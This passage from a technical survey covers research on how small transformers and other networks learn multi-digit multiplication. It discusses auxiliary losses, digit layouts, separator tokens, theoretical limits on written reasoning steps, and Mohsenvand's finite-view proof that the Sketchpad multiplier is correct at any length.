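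The researchers then looked for the running column total in both networks using probes, which are simple formulas fitted after training to estimate a value from a network's internal state. The probes were much more accurate on the successful network than on the other. An accurate probe shows that a value is present in a network, but not that the network uses it.

The attention patterns suggest how the network gets this total. While it reads the second operand and writes the first digits of the answer, each head in the first layer attends to a pair of operand digits. The result stays at that position, where heads in the second layer can find it later. For the hundreds digit of 8331 × 5015, the network needs these digit products:

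| Position where the first layer stores the pair | Digit pairs | Products in this example |
|---|---|---|
| b_0, the units digit of the second operand | a_2 and b_0 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| b_2, its hundreds digit | a_1 and b_1, a_0 and b_2 | 3 × 1 = 3, 1 × 0 = 0 |
| c_0, the units digit of the answer | a_1 and b_0, a_0 and b_1 | 3 × 5 = 15, 1 × 1 = 1 |

The first three products belong to the hundreds column and add up to 18. The last two belong to the tens column and, in this example, produce a carry of 1. The running total is therefore 19, and the network writes 9. One more product, a_0 times b_0, can affect the tens column, but the researchers could not say for certain where the network gets it.

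For each output digit, these links form a directed graph like a small tree. Dziri and colleagues drew similar computation graphs for multiplication, but here the researchers read the links from a trained network's attention patterns.

A first-layer head does not multiply the two digits itself. It outputs a weighted average of one internal vector (list of numbers) for each digit:

output = α A_i + (1 − α) B_j

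A_i represents the digit a_i, B_j represents b_j, and α is the share of attention on a_i. The possible outputs form a Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one member from each of two sets. When plotted, they form ten clusters, one for each value of one digit. Each cluster contains ten similarly arranged points, one for each value of the other digit. The output therefore identifies both digits, and later parts of the network can compute what their product contributes.

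In its last layer, the network also represents the even digits as the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits as the corners of another, parallel to it. Six wave patterns reproduce these representations almost perfectly. The paper also reports a perfect fit with ten wave patterns, but ten patterns can reproduce any arrangement of ten digits.

### Training on the running column totals

If the network trained on answers fails because it does not keep track of the running totals, then training it to predict them should help. Bai and colleagues tested this by adding a second term to the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Let t_k = s_k + r_(k−1) be the running total in column k. From the output of each of two second-layer heads, a small linear formula makes an estimate z_k of that total just before the network writes digit c_k. The new loss is

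L = L_LM + λ L_aux

L_aux = (1/H) Σ_h (1/8) Σ_k (z_k^h − t_k)²

L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss, λ sets the weight of the new term, h indexes the H = 2 heads, and k indexes the eight digits of the product. For 8331 × 5015, the targets from right to left are 5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4, and the last digit of each target is the corresponding digit of the product.

With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps. It learned the two lowest digits and the leading digit first, then the others, with c_5 last. Its attention formed trees much like those of the other successful network, though one head also attended to all the needed operand digits at once.

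The result shows that two layers are enough to multiply four-digit operands and that gradient-based training can find suitable weights. It fits the researchers' diagnosis that the ordinary network lacks long-range dependencies, the links between an answer digit and all the operand digits that affect it. But the added loss also trains the network to compute a specific intermediate value, so missing links may not have been the only obstacle.

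The method also requires software that can already multiply, because software has to calculate every running total for the training examples. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the fix is specific to this task. Implicit chain of thought is more general because it works with any written solution. Yuntian Deng and colleagues also used it on school word problems, where Mistral 7B scored 51%, compared with 38% when trained on answers alone and 68% when it wrote the steps.

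### An earlier route to five-digit operands

Qiu and colleagues had already trained a small transformer in 2024 to multiply five-digit numbers with 99.9% accuracy, without written steps or an added loss. They began with a one-layer network that multiplied a five-digit number by a single digit and split that task into subtasks such as multiplying two digits, producing a carry and using it.

The network learned these in order of difficulty. It first got digit products without carries right, then those with carries. It then learned to add an incoming carry, and finally to handle cases in which one carry causes another, as in 47,134 × 9 = 424,206. The later paper *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this order with the way people learn arithmetic. The resemblance is weak evidence of a shared process, since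 any learner must be able to produce a carry before using one.

Qiu and colleagues found that the network worked on the subtasks in parallel. With three attention heads, one computed the digit product, the other two handled carries, and a later component combined their results. Disabling the digit-product head impaired that subtask most. The heads attended to only three neighbouring digits, so the network was less accurate on longer chains of carries. When the network wrote the answer in reverse, one head could attend to the digits already written instead, and accuracy rose from 89.8% to 99.3%.

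The one-layer network failed completely when both operands had five digits. To find out why, the researchers set some digits of the multiplier to zero:

| Multiplier | Example | Exact-match accuracy | Where the errors were |
|---|---|---|---|
| One non-zero place | 00007 | 85.3% | A few errors in the lower middle digits |
| Both end places | 30007 | 16.8% | Mostly the two digits where the rows overlap |
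| All five places | 34,827 | 0% | Six middle digits, only 10–13% right each |

With a multiplier such as 30,007, the network has to combine two rows that overlap in only two digits of the answer. It got those two digits right 29% and 40% of the time, compared with at least 85% for every other digit. The same network could produce a single row fairly well, so the difficulty was in combining the rows.

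Three changes solved the problem together. The researchers reversed the answer, added layers, and included more simple examples, in which only one digit of the multiplier could vary. Accuracy then depended on the number of layers:

| Layers | Answer in normal order | Answer reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 33.6% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 97.4% |
| 8 | 64.9% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 79.1% | 99.9% |

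Without the extra simple examples, a deep network that wrote its answers in reverse reached only 8.7% accuracy. Too many simple examples also lowered accuracy, because they left too few hard ones in the training data.

### A space between the digits

An even smaller change, adding a space token between digits, can make a large difference. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer network on a million problems with operands of up to four digits, using only the ordinary next-token loss. The answer was in normal order, leading digit first, and each digit had its own token even without the spaces. Three runs with spaces got 89%, 80% and 78% of products right, while a single run without them got 1%.

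They suggest that the space gives the network a free position to prepare the next digit. Without spaces, the position that predicts a digit also has to represent the digit just written. However, the spaces also give the network more positions to compute in, and the experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

The network learned the outermost digits first and worked inwards when trained with the spaces, but never learned the middle digits without them. Most of the remaining errors in the best networks were off by one in the two middle digits, as would happen if a carry were one too high or too low.

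Satariyan and colleagues also found that just before a digit, the network's internal states lie on a ring, and the position on the ring corresponds to the incoming carry. To test whether the network uses this, they took pairs of problems that nearly always had the same column sum but had different carries, 5 and 10, and copied the state at the space before the digit from one problem into the other. For one middle digit, copying after the fifth layer changed the answer to match the copied carry in up to 84% of cases. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because changing the state changed the answer. However, because the column sums matched, the test does not show whether the state holds the carry or the running column total.

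Putting spaces between digits is not always enough. Chunyuan Deng and colleagues also did this when they fine-tuned their two open models, but they used at most 64,800 examples, and the models remained unreliable on the middle digits of longer products.

### How far the diagnosis extends

Bai and colleagues blame the standard training method, in which gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that reduce the error) trains a transformer to predict the next token. Their experiment supports this, but only for one layout and 80,800 examples. Qiu and colleagues and Satariyan and colleagues used the same method and succeeded after changing the layout or the choice of examples. GPT-2 Small, trained on ten times as many examples as Bai and colleagues used, reached 29% on four-digit operands. The method can therefore work, but its success depends on details that don't affect the arithmetic. There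 is a separate dispute over whether multiplication needs long-range dependencies at all, or only in some layouts.

A University of Chicago summary, *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, claims more than the experiments showed. It says that a model under standard training stays stuck however large it is, but the largest network in the comparison had 12 layers. It also says that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication, which Baherwani and colleagues' 2026 results contradict.

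All the successful networks in this section are small, and the researchers tested them only at the operand lengths they had trained on. Someone who needs several lengths would have to train and test for each.

### What is known about large models

Large models learn arithmetic from general text as well as from exercises, and may do it differently. Satariyan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which pretrained models used many rules of thumb, each useful for a limited range of numbers, and had no separate mechanism for carries. They consider these findings compatible with their own because those models had not been trained in a format that gave the carry its own position.

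Other studies found more orderly mechanisms. *All for One* (2025) identifies one set of connections that handles calculations with two or three numbers, whether in symbols or in words. These connections bring information from the other tokens to the last one, where the model computes the result. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for different digit positions, which is closer to what Qiu and colleagues saw in their small network. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), in models that are good at arithmetic, attention moves information and the feed-forward component of each layer combines it, while models that are bad at arithmetic lack this clear division.

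These studies mostly concern short calculations, such as 143 + 81 or 3 + 4 + 5. Rules of thumb may be enough for those, but they are unlikely to get 99% of four-digit products right without written steps, as Qwen3.5-397B did in Baherwani and colleagues' test. That model must have a more exact method for the middle digits. The method could resemble the trees or rings in the small networks, but the studies of short sums cannot show whether it does.

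## How much working must be written, and in what layout

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary training to long-range dependencies, where an answer digit depends on operand digits far away in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disagrees. A child doing long multiplication looks at only two digits and a carry at each step. Wei argues that the long distances appear because researchers write both numbers on one line and give the network a fixed number of layers to combine them.

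Wei calls such a difficulty a "mirage" if it disappears under another layout and type of network, and if the new rule is simpler and works on longer numbers. The second condition is needed because a Turing machine can carry out any computation in small local steps, so finding a local method proves little by itself.

### Wei's grid

Wei works in binary, where every digit product is 0 or 1. For two n-bit numbers, the grid has 2n rows and n columns, both counted from 0. The cell in row i and column j starts with the product a_i b_j, and the lower half of the grid starts with zeros. Two rules then apply to the whole grid, over and over:

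1. Every value outside column 0 moves one row down and one column to the left. This keeps i + j the same, so a_i b_j arrives in row i + j of column 0, which is its place in the answer.
2. Each cell in column 0 divides its value by 2, keeps the remainder and passes the rest to the cell below as a carry. It also adds any carry and any product that arrive in the same step.

Wei's example is 5 × 7 = 35, or 101 × 111 in binary. Rows 0 and 2 of the grid start as 1 1 1, and all other rows start as 0 0 0. Column 0 then changes as follows.

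| Step | Row 0 | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 | Row 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After two steps, every product has arrived and column 0 holds the column sums. The 2 in row 2 then becomes 0 and sends a carry down, which turns the 1 in row 3 into a 2, and so on until the carry reaches row 5. The result, read from row 5 up to row 0, is 100011, or 35. A sixth step changes nothing, so the calculation stops.

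The products for one place arrive one at a time, and each carry moves on in the next step, so no cell holds more than 3, however long the numbers are. In ordinary column multiplication, the running totals grow with the length of the numbers. Wei tested only binary numbers. The same rules in decimal would need cells that hold values up to 99.

### A network with 321 weights

Wei trained a neural cellular automaton to imitate these rules instead of programming them in. This small network calculates each cell's next value from the 3 × 3 block of cells around it. The training examples were grids for numbers of 2 to 6 bits, taken from random stages of the calculation, each paired with the correct next grid. Software rounds every cell to a whole number after each step, so small errors cannot build up. Training took 15 seconds.

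When applied repeatedly until the grid stopped changing, the network got every test product right at every length up to 4,096 bits (about 1,230 decimal digits) per operand. Wei tested 200 pairs of numbers at each length up to 16 bits and 50 pairs at each longer length. A perfect score on 50 pairs puts a lower bound of 94% on accuracy at that length. All ten training runs, each from a different random starting point, succeeded.

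Random operands also make an easy test, because they rarely produce long carries. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) gives the probability that a carry travels k places in a random binary sum as 2^(−k), so random tests will not reveal a failure on carries of more than about 20 places. At 4,096 bits, the last product reaches column 0 after 4,095 steps, and Wei reports a total of 4,106 steps, so few carries can have travelled far after the last product arrived.

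The Neural GPU, an older network introduced in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015), shows that this gap in testing can matter. It also applies a small local update repeatedly. *Emergent Models* (Bocchese, Giacobbo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network learned from binary numbers of up to 20 bits and then multiplied 2,000-bit numbers perfectly. Price and colleagues trained larger versions on decimal numbers. One version got over 99% of random 100-digit products right but failed much more often when the product required long carries. It could multiply 2 × 2, but not when 99 zeros preceded each 2. Rounding to whole numbers makes such failures less likely in Wei's network, but the published tests don't rule them out.

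### Why the transformers failed on the same grid

Wei gave the same grids to five other networks: three small transformers, a Mamba network, which reads the cells as a sequence, and a simple network that sees one cell at a time. All five reportedly predicted the next grid with 100% accuracy in training. But when Wei ran them repeatedly, they got no products right beyond the training lengths. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention dividing its weight among all the cells. A 6-bit problem has 72 cells and a 64-bit problem has 8,192, so a split that worked on the small grid no longer works on the large one.

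The comparison is weaker than it looks. A cell's next value depends on its neighbours, so the network that sees one cell at a time cannot have reached 100% accuracy. One of the transformers had no information about position, which would make it hard to tell a neighbouring cell from a distant one. Wei drew the training grids from up to 4n steps into a calculation that usually takes about n, so most of them were probably finished calculations, for which the correct next step is to change nothing.

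Mohsenvand's Sketchpad, which made no errors, is better evidence of what a transformer can do than Wei's test. Its network takes only three cells as input at a time, however long the numbers are. The failures in Wei's test are therefore evidence against giving a transformer the whole grid at every step, but not against using one.

### Does the grid remove the dependency?

Conventional code fills the grid with every digit product before the network runs. It multiplies each bit of one number by each bit of the other, including bits at opposite ends of the operands, so the network only has to add the results. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that addition is the easier part, because at ordinary precision their transformer for adding many numbers has a constant size, unlike their transformer for multiplication.

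Wei's network had two other advantages. Its input includes whether each cell is odd or even, which is most of what it needs to compute a binary carry, and its training examples came from software that already followed the correct rules. The network is not a language model, so it cannot read a question or write an answer.

An outer loop applies the network about n times, whereas a transformer that answers directly has the same number of layers for every problem. At 4,096 bits, the loop makes nearly 140 billion cell updates. A transformer that can write out its steps would be a fairer comparison.

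Results from the Neural GPU suggest that this repetition matters more than the grid. The model received the two numbers one after the other, with no table of products, and still learned to multiply numbers much longer than those in its training data.

Much of the dispute arises because Bai and colleagues and Wei use "dependency" differently. Bai and colleagues mean that distant operand digits can change an output digit, which is true of multiplication in any layout. Wei means that a single step has to use information from far away, which depends on the layout and the network. Wei accepts that information still crosses the grid, one cell at a time. The experiment supports Wei's narrower claim, but it doesn't refute Bai and colleagues' account of what went wrong in a two-layer transformer that had to answer directly.

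### A lower limit on written steps

A language model repeats a computation by writing out steps. Amiri and colleagues studied how few written tokens are enough under hard attention, a simplification in which each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. They found that, under this restriction, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads needs a number of written tokens at least proportional to N to compute the middle bit of the product of two N-bit numbers.

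The proof fixes a small share of the operand bits so that the attention heads focus on them. Each value inside the network then depends on only a few of the remaining bits, and for each token the model writes, fixing a few more bits determines that token. If the model writes far fewer than N tokens, its whole text, including the answer, can be determined while most of the operand bits are still free to vary. Changing those free bits can change the middle bit of the true product, so the model must be wrong for some operands. The proof holds for any position encoding, so better position markers cannot remove the limit.

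Long multiplication needs about N² steps, far more than this minimum. Amiri and colleagues also constructed a layout based on the Fourier transform that needs about N log N steps. This layout converts each number into a list of values, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and converts the result back. Small transformers trained on it got at least 99.8% of products right at every length tested, from 8 to 16 bits. Without written steps, similar networks failed to generalise.

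The 2025 theorem concerns a single bit, so it doesn't settle whether a model writing a whole product could use the digits it has already written as working. Amiri and colleagues conjectured that those digits are almost useless for this purpose.

Baliga and Kim (2026), in *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention*, proved the conjecture for numbers of at least two bits. They also found an error in the step by which the 2025 paper derived a limit for whole products from it, and proved such a limit by another route. Their model is more general, because each head can read the k highest-scoring positions for any fixed k. For random N-bit operands and large enough N, if the model writes at most c_0 N tokens besides the product, then

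P(exact product) ≤ e^(−c_1 N)

The positive constants c_0 and c_1 depend on the number of layers, heads and positions read. The chance of success therefore shrinks exponentially as the numbers get longer, even for typical operands. The theorem holds for decimal numbers and for either digit order, so writing the answer in reverse does not avoid the limit.

A fixed transformer of the kind Baliga and Kim studied does almost no better than guessing at the next bit of the product when N is large, although its input contains both operands in full. That is enough information to do much better, because a solver with no restrictions can predict the bit at least 87.5% of the time from one whole operand, the last three bits of the other and the first N − 1 bits of the product.

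They also proved that a number of extra tokens proportional to N is enough. Their one-layer, one-head construction again uses a Fourier transform, but it packs several bits into each token. Its vocabulary grows with N, and each operand length needs its own network. Nobody has yet shown that a single transformer can run this construction at every length.

### What the theorems leave open

The limits are weak at the lengths people normally use. Baliga and Kim calculated exact figures for the simplest case, one layer with one head that reads one position. At 1,000 bits, or about 301 decimal digits, such a model gets at most 0.8% of products right with no extra tokens, 3.2% with one and 12.6% with two. With three, the upper limit is no longer below 50%. For deeper networks, the theorem guarantees that suitable constants exist but doesn't give useful values for them.

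Real language models also use ordinary attention, which can combine information from every position at once. Feng and colleagues' direct multiplier uses this kind of attention and needs no written steps. Baliga and Kim show that even a narrow network with ordinary attention can use fewer tokens than their lower limit if it rounds its numbers in a specified way. If each attention head's output is noisy enough, the number of tokens must again grow in proportion to N. They leave open how this noise compares with rounding errors in real hardware.

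Small networks that multiply four-digit numbers without written steps do not contradict these results, because the theorems concern networks that stay the same size while N grows without limit. A four-digit number has at most 14 bits, and a few heads can read all of an input that short. In the first layer of the network that Bai and colleagues examined, each of four heads reads a pair of digits, so together they could collect all eight operand digits at one position.

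Under hard attention, longer operands would eventually need more heads, more layers or more written tokens. Amiri and colleagues expect that methods that gradually remove written steps will run into this limit. Yuntian Deng and colleagues could remove every step for 9-digit operands but not for 11-digit ones. This result fits the prediction, but it could also be due to a limit of their training method.

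### Choosing a layout and a token budget

A good layout keeps the amount of information in each step fixed and makes that information easy to find. In a line of text, the digits a model must combine get further apart as the operands grow. A runtime can show the model only the relevant cells. Without a runtime, the developer can label the digits with their positions. Amiri and colleagues found that such labels improved training when the model had to match entries from two long lists.

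Developers should test a layout before relying on it. Price and colleagues found that aligning the operands digit by digit helped the Neural GPU learn addition but made multiplication harder. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017) reports that a revised version of the network learned decimal multiplication only after the researchers wrote each digit as four bits. This made the text four times as long, but two of five models trained on five-digit numbers had error rates below 1% on 50-digit numbers.

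The token budget should depend on the layout and the length of the longest operands. If a model multiplies two n-digit numbers row by row, writing each row with its trailing zeros and adding it to a running subtotal, the rows and subtotals take at most about 3n² + n digits.

| Digits per operand | Digits of working |
|---|---|
| 10 | 310 |
| 20 | 1,220 |
| 50 | 7,550 |
| 100 | 30,100 |

With one token per digit, the working for 100-digit operands would nearly fill the 32,768 tokens that Mohsenvand allowed, before counting carries, labels or the answer. Doubling the operand length requires about four times as many tokens. The theoretical minimum grows only in proportion to the length, but it comes from a specially built network and isn't a realistic target for a general-purpose model.

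Models also write more than they need to. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks other than multiplication, including deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros and whether a path connects two points in a network. The researchers proved, for another simplified model of a transformer, that the number of written steps must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. GPT-5.2's token use grew at about that rate, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens. Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers set the token budget too low.

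A developer should therefore measure how many tokens the model uses on its longest problems and set the token limit well above that. If the limit cannot be set high enough to fit the working, a more compact layout or a calculator is better than telling the model to be brief.

The extra tokens also need to contain intermediate results. Amiri and colleagues proved this for parity, which means deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones. A model with hard attention can solve parity in a number of written steps proportional to the string's length. If the model may write only dots before the answer, the number of dots it needs grows faster than any power of that length.

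## Proving a multiplier correct for numbers of any length

A model that gets 120 out of 120 products right could still have an error rate of 2.5%. A longer test would lower that figure, but never to zero. Mohsenvand's Sketchpad avoids sampling by having a network do long multiplication in steps so small that a laptop can test every possible input to a step in a few minutes. If the network gets them all right, a short proof extends the result to numbers of any length, provided that the software around the network also works correctly.

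### The steps for 29 × 43

Sketchpad keeps the whole calculation on a sheet, which is a grid of cells that are either blank or hold one digit. The network is Qwen3.5-0.8B, an image-reading model with about 0.8 billion weights, plus an adapter of 10.2 million trained weights. A runtime of a few hundred lines of code writes the operands on the sheet. At each step, it gives the network a picture of three cells, called a view, and the name of the current operation. In a single forward pass, the network outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation. The runtime then writes the digit and carry on the sheet and moves to the next view. The network receives no other part of the sheet, so it can use a digit or carry from an earlier step only if the current view includes it.

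Multiplication uses five operations. MUL multiplies two digits and adds a carry. ADD adds the resulting digit to the running total on the sheet, and ADZ does the same at the end of a row. FLS writes down any carry left over from the additions, and NXT looks for another digit in the multiplier. The calculation of 29 × 43 begins like this:

| Step | Operation | Cells in view | Digit | Carry | Next |
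|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MUL | 9, 3, no carry | 7 | 2 | ADD |
| 2 | ADD | no carry, 7, blank total | 7 | none | MUL |
| 3 | MUL | 2, 3, carry 2 | 8 | 0 | ADD |
| 4 | ADD | no carry, 8, blank total | 8 | none | MUL |
| 5 | MUL | blank, 3, carry 0 | 0 | 0 | ADZ |
| 6 | ADZ | no carry, 0, blank total | 0 | none | FLS |
| 7 | FLS | no carry | none | – | NXT |
| 8 | NXT | 4 | – | – | MUL |
| 9 | MUL | 9, 4, no carry | 6 | 3 | ADD |
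| 10 | ADD | no carry, 6, total 8 | 4 | 1 | MUL |
| 11 | MUL | 2, 4, carry 3 | 1 | 1 | ADD |
| 12 | ADD | carry 1, 1, total 0 | 2 | none | MUL |

After step 8, the running total is 087, which is 29 × 3. The second row starts one place to the left, so step 10 changes the 8 to a 4 and step 12 changes the 0 to a 2. The last four steps write the leading 1, find no further digit in 43 and stop, leaving 1247.

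### From a list of views to every product

Because a view has only three cells, it is possible to list every view that multiplication can produce.

| Operation | Possible contents of the cells | Views |
|---|---|---|
| MUL | 11 multiplicand digits (including blank) × 10 multiplier digits × 10 carries (blank or 0–8) | 1,100 |
| ADD | 2 carries × 10 product digits × 11 total digits (including blank) | 220 |
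| ADZ | the same as ADD | 220 |
| FLS | carry or no carry | 2 |
| NXT | a digit or blank | 11 |
| All | | 1,553 |

Longer operands need more steps but add nothing to this list. The carry from MUL never exceeds 8, and the carry from ADD never exceeds 1. Sketchpad can also add, subtract, divide, and find square roots and greatest common divisors. These tasks need four extra operations, which bring the total to 2,446 views. *Executing Arithmetic* has no such list, because each of its steps contains both operands in full.

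Let f(v) be the network's output for view v, and T(v) the correct output. Let R be the set of all views that come up when someone carries out the procedure correctly, for any operands. Mohsenvand's first theorem is

every run is correct at every step ⇔ f(v) = T(v) for every v in R

Checking the views in R is enough because correct outputs never lead to a view outside it. The operands determine the first view, which is in R. If the network gives the correct output for that view, the sheet looks exactly as it would in a correct calculation, so the next view is also in R, and the same holds for every later view. Conversely, the network must be correct on every view in R, because each one comes up in some calculation that a wrong output would spoil. This half of the theorem assumes that two different outputs always leave the procedure in different states.

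The check establishes that p is exactly 1 in the compounding formula p^m, so p^m is also 1 for any number of steps. Long chains of carries, which caused the Neural GPU to fail, are no harder than short ones because they only repeat views from the list. Mohsenvand wrote his proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument.

### Why the network must not see its earlier steps

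A model that writes out its working reads everything it has written so far. Its input grows with every step, so nobody can list all the inputs. Mohsenvand's second theorem shows that testing cannot make up for this:

for every finite set of tests, some model passes them all but fails on a longer run

His proof constructs such a model for a very simple task, remembering a state that never changes. The model gives the right answer a lead of R over the wrong one. It also has one attention head that reads the whole text and adds this amount to the wrong answer's score:

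4Rk / (e^c + n)

Here n is the number of tokens after the first, k is the number of those that are input symbols, and c is a constant in the weights. In a short text, e^c is large compared with n and k, so the added amount is less than R and the answer is correct. As the text grows, about half of its tokens are input symbols, and the added amount rises towards 2R.

If the longest test has M tokens, setting e^c to 3M + 5 lets the model pass every test. With M = 100, it gives the right answer for the first 151 steps and the wrong one after that. The same model is correct at every length if it is given only the current step.

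The theorem shows that correct outputs on a finite set of tests cannot rule out that GPT-6.1 Sol gets products wrong beyond some length, though knowledge of the weights could. It does not show that GPT-6.1 Sol actually fails, because Mohsenvand built this model to fail. Mohsenvand also proved that a model that reads its earlier steps is exact at every length if those steps never change any score by more than a fixed amount and its smallest lead is more than twice that amount.

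Trained networks can also have faults that tests miss. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) trained transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct. They trained 150 networks for each of three operand lengths and gave them two strict checks, each with up to 20,000 pairs of numbers, then tested them on pairs kept out of training.

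| Bits per operand | Networks with errors, of 150 | Median errors in those networks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 44 | 15.5 |

No two of the ten faulty networks at 10 bits failed on the same input. A random sample would need 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the test set, to have a 95% chance of catching all ten. This difficulty arises even at a fixed length, where a complete list of inputs exists but is long, whereas Sketchpad's list is short enough to check in full.

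### Margins and rounding

The same weights can give slightly different results on different hardware, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. Mohsenvand therefore measured how far each correct answer was ahead. A network gives every token a score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. The margin m(v) of a view is the lead of the correct token over its closest rival, taken at the output position where that lead is smallest. If rounding changes each score by at most τ, the third theorem is

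m(v) > 2τ for every view ⇒ every run is still correct

The factor of two is there because rounding could lower the correct token's score by τ and raise a rival's by τ.

Mohsenvand ran the check on an Apple M4 laptop, with the network running in a web browser using 16-bit numbers. All 2,446 views passed in 3.5 minutes. The smallest margin was 3.02, for 5 + 6 with no incoming carry, which makes the correct token about 20 times as probable as the next. With that margin, the result holds as long as no score changes by 1.51 or more. The 5 + 6 view belongs to plain addition, which multiplication doesn't use. The smallest margin among the multiplication views was 6.52, so their results hold for score changes of up to about 3.26.

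The check processes one view at a time, but in normal use the network may process up to 32 together, which changes the rounding. Mohsenvand put every view into random batches of 2, 4 and 32, and no score changed by more than 1.09. Twice that is 2.18, which is below 3.02. However, he could try only some of the possible batches, so this part of the evidence comes from a sample.

Larger changes to the number format can break the network. In an earlier version of the adapter, storing weights in 4 bits moved some margins from +9.4 to −8.9, which turned right answers into wrong ones.

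### Training the network

The original Qwen3.5-0.8B can hardly do any of these steps. It passed 12 of the 2,446 views, and all 12 were additions that only copy a digit. With eight solved views in the prompt, it passed 158 of 2,380.

Mohsenvand trained the adapter on the full list of views with their correct outputs. Besides the usual next-token loss, he used a penalty of 4 − m for each output with a margin m below 4, and another penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary text. Every 100 training steps, software checked the whole list and trained the network further on views with margins below 2. Training stopped once every margin was at least 3. It started from an earlier adapter that could already add and multiply, and took 20 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor.

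The training examples include every view the network will receive, so it can be tested on them even if it has memorised them. Normally such a test would be a mistake, because the network could have memorised the examples without learning a rule that works elsewhere.

Passing the list doesn't show how the network finds each answer, which Mohsenvand examined separately. He changed the network's internal state at different layers to try to make it give a different digit, and recorded where this worked. For multiplication steps, the change never worked when made immediately after layer 19 and always worked when made immediately after layer 20, so the network determines the digit in layer 20 of its 24.

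### Earlier finite checks

This way of checking a learned procedure predates current language models. Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, trained a small network to add numbers on a grid, one column at a time. The network's internal memory normally carried over from column to column, so its behaviour could depend on how many columns it had already added. They changed the training examples so that the addition program called itself for each new column, which reset the memory.

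After this change, each call depended on only two neighbouring columns. Cai and colleagues built 20,181 addition problems that cover every pair of neighbouring columns for numbers of equal length without leading zeros. The network had trained on only 200 worked examples of up to three digits, but it solved all 20,181 problems, which proves that it can add such numbers at any length. The version without resets also got every sum right in tests of up to 5,000 digits, but no finite check could prove it correct. Cai and colleagues verified three sorting programs in the same way, but they did not verify multiplication.

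Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, applied a finite check to a large language model without training it further. They used a Lag system, a very simple computer that works on a line of symbols. At each step, it looks up a rule for the first two symbols, adds one or two symbols to the end of the line, and deletes the first symbol in the line. Their system has 1,857 rules and is universal, meaning it can run any program given enough time and space.

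Llama 4, an open-weight model from Meta, received all 1,857 rules in a fixed prompt and was shown one pair of symbols at a time. When the software always took the most probable token, the model applied every rule correctly. By the same induction as in Sketchpad, it can therefore run any program, including one that multiplies numbers of any length.

This isn't a practical way to multiply, because the program would have to run on a simulated Turing machine, which would take far more steps than long multiplication. Lewandowski and colleagues also got networks with random, untrained weights to apply all the rules, after training a separate component to translate the symbols into a form those networks could use. Passing the check therefore isn't evidence that a model learned to calculate during training.

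They checked only whether each output was right and did not measure margins, so it is unclear how much numerical disturbance would break the result. Their choice of model also shows why open weights matter for this kind of proof. They first obtained the result with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since retired, so nobody can repeat that check. The original system, in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), had 2,027 rules.

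### What the proof takes for granted

The theorems assume that the runtime shows the network the right cells and stores the results in the right places. Mohsenvand did not prove this in Lean for the code he uses. If the runtime had the same indexing error as Tuncer and colleagues' pseudocode, it would show the network the wrong digit of the multiplier. The network could then answer every view correctly, and the product of 29 and 43 would still come out as 1,177 instead of 1,247.

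There is good evidence against such an error, though it comes only from ordinary software testing. The runtime checks at each step that the view is on the list. Mohsenvand also ran 1,000 random problems for each procedure and found no view outside the list. The code is short and the method is centuries old, so formally proving the runtime correct looks feasible.

The certificate, the file that records all the margins, applies to one set of model files on one device. When a user opens Sketchpad on a different graphics processor, the software by default rechecks only the 10% of views with the lowest margins. The guarantee requires the full check, which the user has to request.

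A network with simpler weights can avoid this dependence on the device. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 small networks whose weights a language model had written directly from a description of the task. Most of these weights are small whole numbers or short binary fractions, so if the terms in every sum stay small enough, standard 32-bit arithmetic adds them in any order without rounding errors. Using this and related arguments, the paper proves 12 of the networks exact, one of them after correcting a constant. One network checks card numbers and is correct for all 10^16 possible inputs. None of the networks is a transformer, and the proofs don't carry over to the 16-bit arithmetic that Sketchpad uses in the browser.

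Bhattacharjee and colleagues also studied a network that finds shortest paths. It passed every test on maps of up to 200 points, but their proof showed that it is exact up to a distance of 4,096 and wrong beyond that. A run confirmed the first error at 4,097. When they deliberately damaged single weights in their networks, 20,000 random tests missed 7.4% of the changes that caused errors.

The most practical objection is speed. Mohsenvand fitted this formula to timings on the M4 laptop:

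seconds ≈ 0.065 × forward passes + 0.037 × views

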